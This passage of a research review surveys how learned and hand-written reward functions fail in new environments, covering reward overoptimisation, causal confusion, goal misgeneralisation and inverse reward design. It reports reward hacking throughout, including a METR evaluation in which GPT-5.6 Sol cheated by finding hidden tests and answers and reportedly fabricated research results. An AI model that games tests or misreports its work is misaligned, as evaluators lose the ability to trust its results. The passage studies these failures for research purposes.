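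When Michaud and colleagues measured how much each pixel affected the network's output, they found that the first image hardly mattered. They guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, giving 0 if a goal block is visible in the second image and 1 if none is. The more obvious rule is to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second. Both rules give the same result on every move the expert makes, because the block disappears from view only when the agent stands on it. Tests on hand-made images confirmed the guess. The output was close to 1 with no goal on the grid, close to 0 with two goals when the agent had just reached one of them, and a large negative number with many goals.

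They then trained policies in a new environment with goals in both corners. The learned reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 for other moves. These values were far from the true ones, but reaching a goal still gave the highest reward, so the policies did almost exactly as well as those trained on the true reward.

A different change would make the same reward fail completely. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes all the goals from the grid when the agent reaches it. The learned reward would then favour destroying the goals, and the agent would earn no true reward. They did not test this, but the learned reward is nearly 1 for an empty grid, so the prediction is fairly safe. As with the locked door in the section on transfer theory, the recordings never included the situation that matters.

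Michaud and colleagues also tested learned rewards on two Atari games. In Seaquest, the reward network relied mostly on the on-screen score, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. In Breakout, the score changes one step late, and the network relied on the ball's position instead. Michaud and colleagues trained policies on the true and learned rewards for 10 million steps, with the score visible and hidden. The reward networks had trained only on images that included the score.

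| Game | Score display | Return with true reward | Return with learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout | Hidden | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Hidden | 934 | 540 |

This is the clean comparison (b) from the first section, and each time the policy trained on the true reward earned 1.7 to 2.9 times the return of the policy trained on the learned reward. Hiding the score made the output of the learned Seaquest reward much noisier, but it reduced the return of the policy trained on that reward by only 24%, compared with 47% for the policy trained on the true reward. The returns have no error estimates, so this difference may be noise. Still, knowing which pixels a reward depends on was a poor guide to whether it would train a good policy.

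The natural remedy is more varied training data. Recordings of grids with no goal, or with two, would have distinguished the shortcut from the true rule. The robot experiments support this, since adding human videos raised success in new scenes and adding failed attempts improved Robometer's ranking of new trajectories. But the designer has to guess which cases to include, and few people would think to record a goal-destroying object unless they had already foreseen the problem.

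### Rewards that cannot train a second policy

In preference-based training, the reward model usually keeps learning from comparisons of the current policy's behaviour, and researchers tend to judge the reward by how well that policy performs.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, instead froze each learned reward after training and used it to train a new, randomly initialised policy in the same environment. A relearning failure occurs when the new policy does badly although the original policy did well. A reward that fails this test can't be expected to train policies from scratch in a new environment. Guided cost learning had already failed a version of the test in Szot and colleagues' point task.

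McKinney and colleagues ran one experiment on the half-cheetah, with forward speed minus a penalty for effort as the true reward. The reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, which a program generated from the true reward with some random errors. McKinney and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the original policy's total training between 1 million and 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Original policies that trained for longer performed better, but the new policies trained on the resulting rewards performed worse.

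They suggest that this happened because a good policy mostly produces good behaviour to compare. With 8 million steps, the comparisons concentrated on segments with high true rewards, so they gave the reward model little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good. A new policy starts out bad and needs that information first. With 1 million steps, the comparisons covered the range much more evenly. The explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis. Adding comparisons of bad behaviour to the 8-million-step runs would have tested it directly.

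Learned rewards failed for a different reason in another experiment, in which an agent moved around a 20 by 20 grid. A wall with a narrow gap separated an inside room from an outside one, and the true reward favoured staying inside. The original policies mostly did so, so the reward network had little data about the outside room and accidentally gave some cells there very high rewards. McKinney and colleagues then calculated a near-optimal policy for each finished reward, which means poor training of the new policies can't explain the results. Some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

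Averaging the rewards of five networks, each trained on a different resample of the comparisons, eliminated these failures, and every new policy did at least as well as its original. Suppose staying inside earns 10 per step, and one network gives an outside cell a reward of 20 while the other four give it 0. The average for that cell is 4, so the agent earns more by staying inside.

An ensemble like this helps only if its members make different mistakes, and reward models for language often make the same ones. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of these models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

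McKinney and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely train new policies on finished rewards. This requires another training run and only detects the problem, but it is a small burden compared with discovering the failure after moving to a new environment. A very simple benchmark may not reveal the problem, however. In a smaller grid with a single rewarded corner, training the original policy for longer caused no noticeable relearning failure.

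### Cues that happen to go with success

A reward model can also predict new preferences accurately and still train terrible policies. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated 52,326 comparisons from the true reward, trained a reward network on them, and then trained policies for a million steps on either the learned or the true reward. The success rates are averages over three random seeds.

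| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the bad policy scored a higher total under the learned reward than the good policy trained on the true reward, so weak optimisation doesn't explain these failures. In the feeding task, the bad policy scored 277 and the good one 124.

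The failure is easiest to explain in the feeding task. Let $x$ be the spoon's position along a line through the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind the head. The true reward includes a penalty for distance, which along this line is $-|x|$. The learned reward behaved more like $-x$. The two are identical in front of the face, where nearly all the recordings took place. At $x = -0.2$, behind the head, the true term is $-0.2$ but the learned one is $+0.2$, so the robot gets a higher learned reward for moving the spoon past the mouth than for stopping at it.

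In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast joint movement correlated slightly with high reward in the training data, and the policy exploited this by spinning far faster than in any recording. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion. Unlike goal misgeneralisation, it lies in the reward model itself.

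Tien and colleagues tried several remedies, with mixed results:

- *More comparisons.* Going from 780 to 52,326 raised success in feeding from 6% to 60%, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching.
- *Fewer irrelevant inputs.* Removing inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, where the reward model had misused an input that really does matter.
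- *A hand-made input.* Telling the reward model whether the robot had just made a successful scratching motion improved scratching dramatically. But then people have specified the hardest part of the reward by hand.
- *A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour.* A second network estimated how far the policy had moved from the reward model's training data, and they subtracted this estimate from the reward. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy exploited the second network as well.
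- *New comparisons during training.* Over 50 rounds, they added comparisons that included the current policy's behaviour and updated the reward. The policies still did badly.

The last result suggests that updating the reward does not always work. It worked well for S3G, the method of Finn and colleagues, but S3G also had demonstrations of successful behaviour to constrain the reward.

A reward model also needs the information that people's preferences depend on. In another set of feeding runs, a reward model that had information about the food trained policies that succeeded 97% of the time. Without that information, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, although the policy itself could not observe the food. This is an advantage of hand-specified rewards, but mainly in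 simulation, where the food's position is available to the program.

These results also limit what a developer can infer from a reward model's accuracy. RoboReward's accuracy correlated strongly with policy success, but when Tien and colleagues added errors to the preferences, reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. The test comparisons came from the same kinds of behaviour as the training comparisons, but the policies behaved in ways that neither set covered.

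### Optimising a reward model too hard

Researchers can more easily measure how far a policy has moved from the reward model's data in language models, because they can compute how much the policy's probabilities have changed. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy, which starts at zero and grows as the probabilities move further from their initial values.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens as a policy trains for longer on an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges and treated its score as the true objective. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model.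 Then they optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score continued to rise. For reinforcement learning, the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

fitted the gold score well. Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $R$ is the gain over the initial policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly it turns into a loss. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

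For illustration, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The peak is then at $d = e \approx 2.72$, a divergence of about 7.4, where the gain is 1.36. Before the peak, at $d = 1$, the gain is 1. After it, at $d = 6$, the gain is

$$6 \times (1 - 0.5 \times \log 6) \approx 0.62$$

and at $d \approx 7.39$ it is zero, so all that training has achieved nothing. A developer who looked only at the learned reward would see steady improvement throughout.

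Random error in the reward model can't produce this shape alone. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting responses with high learned scores then raises the true score and the noise equally, so half of the apparent gain is real and the true score never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to systematic errors on unfamiliar responses. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may still give longer answers higher scores after the extra length stops helping.

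Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and a higher peak. More data also helped, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons brought almost no benefit. Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues also tested the standard protection in RLHF, a penalty for KL divergence from the initial policy. The penalty acted like stopping training early. At any given divergence, policies trained with it had no better gold scores than policies trained without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but it fits the theorem of Fluri and colleagues that such penalties don't remove the problem in general.

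Collecting new preferences and updating the reward model looks more promising in theory. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and each round starts with a reward model as good as the first, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. In the example, splitting the distance of 6 into four rounds would raise the gain from 0.62 to about 4.8. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds are too short. The final reward model may also suffer from relearning failure.

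Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not stop the win rate from declining.

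### More data, and how far it goes

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer, larger models and focused on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the learned reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion. The training data ranged from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts covering code, mathematics and other topics.

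They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts. For each prompt, they generated 8,192 responses and chose the one with the highest learned reward among $N$ of them. A larger $N$ means stronger optimisation of the learned reward. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any $N$.

This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. With the smallest reward model, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a plain $\log M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The square root is therefore less certain than the strongly diminishing returns. Under the fitted form, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak about four-fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000, but takes 50 times as many new comparisons.

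The same form appears in their theory. In a simplified model, the gain over the initial policy can't exceed

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among responses, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, further divergence can't raise this limit. A developer should therefore allow the policy to move further only as the logarithm of the amount of data grows. This gives the drift penalty a clearer purpose: it should match the policy's freedom to how much the reward model knows.

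The pattern persisted when Aouad and colleagues added realistic errors that changed about a third of the preference labels. But they only selected or reweighted responses from an existing policy, without training one. A trained policy can reach responses that the original policy would almost never produce, where a reward model is more likely to be wrong. The gold model also stands in for people, so neither this study nor that of Gao and colleagues captures errors in people's judgements. The test prompts were new, but neither study measured how the curve changes when a policy moves to a different domain.

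### Why DeepSeek-R1 used rules for reasoning

Developers can avoid these problems in some domains by not using a learned reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental version of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, using rules that checked the accuracy and format of its answers. When it introduced DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, the company said it had avoided neural reward models for R1-Zero because they may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes extra computing and complicates the process.

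DeepSeek applied this policy only to reasoning. For the final version of R1, it used reward models to score helpfulness and harmlessness, for which it had no rule. Later systems have not kept strictly to rules even for reasoning. In November 2025, DeepSeekMath-V2 used a language model to grade mathematical proofs and trained the proof-writing model on the grades. Checking final answers with a rule doesn't establish whether a proof is sound. DeepSeek kept improving the grader as the proofs became harder to check, thus applying the remedy of updating the reward during training. Aggarwal and colleagues' reasoning judges beat a rule even on problems the rule could check, which is another reason to doubt that rules are always better.

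Language models used as graders can be fooled even when they have a reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that many such graders sometimes accepted a response containing only a colon, or only an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". In one of their training runs, the policy learned to exploit this and stopped solving the problems. They greatly reduced the errors by training a new judge on examples of these empty openings, labelled as wrong. As with the missing goals in the gridworld, the fix was wider training data, which covers only the exploits that somebody has already noticed.

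### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Training a policy is an expensive way to find out that a reward is bad, and it can be dangerous on a real robot. It also leaves open whether the reward or the training was at fault. Gleave and colleagues proposed a direct measure in 2020, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It removes potential-based shaping from two rewards and then computes

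$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a set of transitions. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, a positive multiple or a constant, and 1 for exact opposites.

How close a learned reward is to the true reward depends on the transitions used to compare them. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between two reward networks and the true reward. The larger network was closer on the reward models' training data (0.210 against 0.233 for the smaller one), but further away on the behaviour of the policies trained with these networks (0.707 against 0.598).

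EPIC has another problem with learned rewards. To remove the shaping, it evaluates the reward on moves between randomly chosen pairs of states, many of which are physically impossible. A reward model has never trained on a robot that teleports across a room, so its output there is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replaced the random states with ones that a model of the dynamics predicts. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, adjusts the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

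$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\right]$$

Here $A$ is a random action, $S'$ is a state the agent could reach from $s$, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$. Any shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ in the reward cancels out. All the moves could really happen except possibly the one in the last term, because $S''$ may not be reachable from $S'$, though the two states are at least close together.

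Wulfe and colleagues tested both measures in two simulated environments. In one, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls, and in the other, a robot arm had to reach a target. They used transitions from random actions to compute each reward's distance from the true reward, then trained policies to see which rewards worked in practice.

| Training reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: true return | Arm: DARD | Arm: EPIC | Arm: true return |
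|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| True reward with hand-written shaping | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Learned by regression on the shaped reward | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

On the arm task, the preference-based reward was closer to the true reward than the regressed one was, as measured by EPIC, but it trained far worse policies. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly. The size of its distances was less informative than the ranking, since an increase from 0.050 to 0.064 corresponded to a fall in return from 82 to 33.

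On the balls task, both learned rewards produced policies with higher returns than the plain true reward did. But hand-written shaping did as well as the reward learned by regression and better than the one learned from preferences, so the advantage came from shaping, which people can also supply.

DARD works poorly when neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward, as with a smooth distance penalty and short time steps. It also assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same after deployment. EPIC allows for any change in the dynamics, but only by relying on the reward model's output for moves the model has never trained on. Both measures require a known reward for comparison, so researchers can use them to help choose a learning method in simulation, but not to certify a reward model for a task whose true reward nobody can write down.

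## How hand-specified rewards fail in new environments

A hand-written reward can't pick up errors from training data, but its designer wrote it with certain environments in mind. It may omit something that matters only in other environments, or a policy may earn a high reward without doing the task. Even a reward that is correct in every environment can train a policy that pursues the wrong goal when the environment changes. These failures need different remedies, and a learned reward helps with only some of them.

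### A formula that leaves out lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a system to recognise them and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while keeping off the grass. When the robot comes to lava, which the recognition system has never encountered, the system's output is arbitrary, and so is the reward. The robot may then drive across the lava if that is the shortest route.

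Alice's formula was right in every environment she considered. A formula with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot can't infer from her choice whether she wants it to avoid lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour in the training environment that scores well under the true reward. The written reward is evidence only about what she wants in that environment, because she didn't check the behaviour anywhere else.

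In their model, the reward for a trajectory $\xi$ is $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ counts features such as the number of grass cells crossed and $w$ gives each feature a weight. Alice writes the weights $\tilde{w}$ for the training environment $\tilde{M}$. A robot that follows them there has average feature counts $\tilde{\phi}$. The probability that the true weights are $w$ is then

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

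Here $P(w)$ is the robot's belief before it receives Alice's formula, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing rewards. $\tilde{Z}(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written, so weights that give every behaviour a high score gain no advantage.

No route in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava count is always zero. This multiplies the weight on lava by zero in both the numerator and $\tilde{Z}(w)$, so Alice's formula does not change the robot's belief about lava. The robot does learn about grass, because the formula made it drive round the lawns.

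Computing $\tilde{Z}(w)$ exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible reward. In one approximation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pretend that the robot has seen $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour the hand-specified reward produces in training, and use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward from them.

### Planning for the worst

Once the robot has a range of possible rewards, it still has to choose a route. Maximising the average reward over the range is the same as planning with the average weights, which throws away the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights from the posterior and choose the route that does best under the worst of them:

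$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{w}\; w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

For example, suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and a lava cell could be worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. A direct route takes five steps and crosses one lava cell, while a detour takes nine steps and avoids it. The direct route is worth −5 on average and the detour −9, so a robot that maximises average reward drives into the lava. A cautious robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because the direct route could be worth −15.

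Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a gridworld by counting how often the robot entered a lava cell. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava and did substantially better than one that took the written reward literally. They also gave it two sensors whose readings had always matched in training but differed for lava, which registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors detected.

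In a harder version, the robot received no terrain indicators, only 50 numbers for each cell, in a pattern that depended on the terrain. The researchers built the written reward in two ways. First, they fitted a linear function to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. This is reward regression, so the literal robot's trips into lava with this reward count against learned rewards too. The cautious robot did about as well with this reward as it had with the indicators. Second, they trained a terrain classifier and assigned a value to each of its outputs. Every method did much worse with this reward, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target.

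A cautious robot can miss out on reward. If the unfamiliar cell in the example above contained gold worth +10, the robot would still take the detour and end up with −9 instead of +5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that the robot will need to ask the designer about unfamiliar things. The result also depends on which kind of caution the robot uses. A robot following Lazzati and Metelli's rule from the section on transfer theory, which minimises the worst-case regret, would drive straight through the lava here, because the direct route can score at most 6 less than the best choice, while the detour can score 14 less.

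The method's candidate rewards must include one close to the true reward, and in the experiments the candidates were all weighted sums of features. The method also needs as input the environments the designer had in mind, which engineers rarely write down.

### One reward for each environment

Alice could also have tested her robot in more places. But tuning one formula for many environments is frustrating, since a change that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then infer a common one. With $N$ environments $\tilde{M}_i$ and written rewards $\tilde{\theta}_i$, the probability of a true reward $\theta$ is

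$$P(\theta \mid \tilde{\theta}_{1:N}, \tilde{M}_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{\theta}_i \mid \theta, \tilde{M}_i)$$

Each factor in the distribution over rewards comes from inverse reward design, so a reward written for a room without a vase doesn't affect how much the robot should avoid vases. The robot plans with the mean of this distribution rather than the worst case.

Two user studies compared designing a separate reward for each environment with designing a single reward for all of them. In the first, 30 people designed rewards for five gridworlds, and in the second, 60 people designed rewards for a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to keep away from a person and a vase. Participants adjusted sliders until the robot's path matched one they had been shown. Designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments.

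Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference step to the single rewards, to test whether it alone explained the advantage of designing rewards separately. This reduced the single rewards' regret in the gridworlds, but the separately designed rewards still did significantly better in both studies.

Separate design worked best when each gridworld contained three or four of the five relevant terrain types. With only two types, the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, each environment was as hard as the whole problem. In both cases the two approaches did about equally well. Separate design saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. Across these follow-up studies, separate design reduced regret by an average of 43.6%.

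This is unusually direct evidence on the report's question, because both rewards came from the same people working with the same environments. The inferred reward did better in new environments than a single formula tuned by hand. But the inferred reward was built from hand-written rewards, and the participants copied a correct path, whereas a real designer has to work out the correct path.

### What experts write by trial and error

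Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. To see how well this works, the researchers gave 30 people with training or research experience in the field an hour to design a reward for a small game.

In the game, an agent lives in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The task is to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. The agent can't eat while thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. A reward function assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

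When the food and water were close together, 83% of the participants' rewards had the right optimal policy, but only 47% did when they were at opposite corners. One participant gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. This reward had the right optimal policy in the first layout but not in the second.

An agent that stays at the water is hungry but never thirsty, and earns 0.5 per step. A trip to the food earns it an extra 0.5 for each step on which it is fed and not thirsty. This state lasts about ten steps if the agent reaches the food before becoming thirsty. But each thirsty step on the way back earns 0.55 less than staying at the water would have. When the food is three steps away, the agent arrives in time on 73% of trips, and a trip gains about 2 points on average. When the food is nine steps away, it arrives in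 time on 39% of trips, and a trip loses about 1.5 points on average, so the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

Booth and colleagues attribute this kind of mistake to how people think about rewards. Most participants (83%) rated how good each situation was, while only 30% mentioned how the reward would add up over time. Ratings that seem sensible for single steps can add up to the wrong total, and the total depends on the environment's layout.

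Trial and error also produced rewards that suited one learning algorithm but not others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well an agent learned from them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. One reward scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

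The theory of substitute rewards would predict this, since the best training reward depends on the agent's weaknesses. It also means that hand-written rewards have something like the relearning failure that McKinney and colleagues found in learned ones. A reward formula can describe the task correctly in a new environment but be useless for training there if the engineer has since changed the algorithm or its settings.

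All of this evidence comes from one very simple game. The participants, mostly students, had an hour. A professional with more time would probably test the hard layouts too, but real tasks have many more than twelve possible layouts, and nobody can test them all.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

A hand-specified reward can fail even when nothing is missing from the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a well-known boat-racing game as an example of reward hacking. The agent earned points during the race and learned to loop in place collecting them instead of winning. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm, which is supposed to find whatever earns the most reward.

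Programming tests have the same weakness. They check a program's output on a limited number of inputs, so a program that recognises those inputs and returns stored answers can pass without solving the problem. An agent that can read files and run commands may also be able to find the expected answers. Passing the tests is a good measure of ability as long as a model has no easier way to pass. A more capable model, or the same model with more tools, may find one. As with the two sensors in the lava experiment, passing and solving occurred together in the environments the designer considered, but they don't always do so in others.

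METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some cases the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

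| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range where METR's tasks are reliable, and METR doesn't believe the model is significantly beyond the state of the art. Still, checking only whether the tests passed would have given an estimate more than 20 times as long as the estimate with cheating counted as failure.

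This is an observation of a finished model, so it doesn't identify the training reward responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol might have learned to cheat from coded tests, a reward model or something else. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks influence how often models cheat. In its own report on the model, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", but the quoted passage doesn't give a cause.

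When rewards are compared using only coded tests, a policy that does well on unfamiliar programming tasks may have generalised, or it may have learned to satisfy the tests. This is less of a concern for Yin and colleagues' policies, which had no tools and so had little opportunity to interfere with the tests.

Replacing the tests with a learned reward would remove these loopholes, but the previous section showed that policies exploit learned rewards too. Policies can also mislead people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which training on feedback made AI systems' answers more convincing to human evaluators but no more accurate.

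### The right reward and the wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. This reward is exactly what the designer wants, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level.

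The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running to the end had earned as much reward in training as going to the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

Success rates can make this failure look like partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and carried on past it. Agents often touch the coin by accident on their way to the end of the level, so the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

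Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent pursuing the wrong goal from one that is lost. Their test compares how probable a path is for an agent pursuing some goal and for one following a fixed set of reactions to its surroundings. In a small gridworld, they constructed paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that a goal-directed agent had produced them. The probability was 7% for a policy that had only memorised a route and wandered when it started somewhere else.

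It can be hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. When the end wall was permeable, the CoinRun agent passed through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. In another game, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys learned to collect keys, and when keys were plentiful, they went out of their way to collect keys they couldn't use.

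More varied training levels help a great deal. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of the level also reached coins placed anywhere else. The reward stayed the same in both cases.

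### Finding the levels that matter

A designer who doesn't know about the problem won't know to move the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied how training could automatically find levels that expose such problems. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner.

Ordinary training maximises the average return. Suppose the return in each maze is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may well produce this mouse. The same mouse fails most of the time in a set of mazes where the cheese is usually elsewhere.

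Minimax regret training adds an adversary that chooses the mazes in which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses mazes with the cheese far from the corner until the mouse learns not to ignore it. Since the mouse can see which maze it is in, some policy is optimal in all of them. A policy within 0.01 of the minimax optimum therefore falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible return in any maze the adversary could have chosen, even if the mix of mazes changes after training.

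The experiments broadly support the theory. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training on random mazes led to the wrong goal. Current methods based on regret were more robust but did not always succeed. The guarantee assumes that the adversary can produce the unusual mazes and that the reward is reliable in them. Neither assumption held for Alice's robot, which had no lava map to train on and a reward that did not account correctly for lava.

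Another approach is to read the policy before using it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy trained to reach a goal while avoiding lava, with both always in the same place. Reading the tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task, and tests confirmed that it got stuck when the goal or lava was somewhere else. This failure looks more like a lack of ability than pursuit of a wrong goal. Reading a large neural network in this way would be much harder.

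### What decides which goal an agent learns

Two goals that earn the same reward in training may differ in how easily a network learns them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a single object in a maze, such as a red cross, then offered them pairs of objects to test what they had learned to value. The experiments covered over 100 training sequences and 276 pairs.

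The agents' choices between objects were surprisingly consistent, though nothing in the training had required this. The researchers scored each object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar test, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature matters more probably depends on the particular objects and the network.

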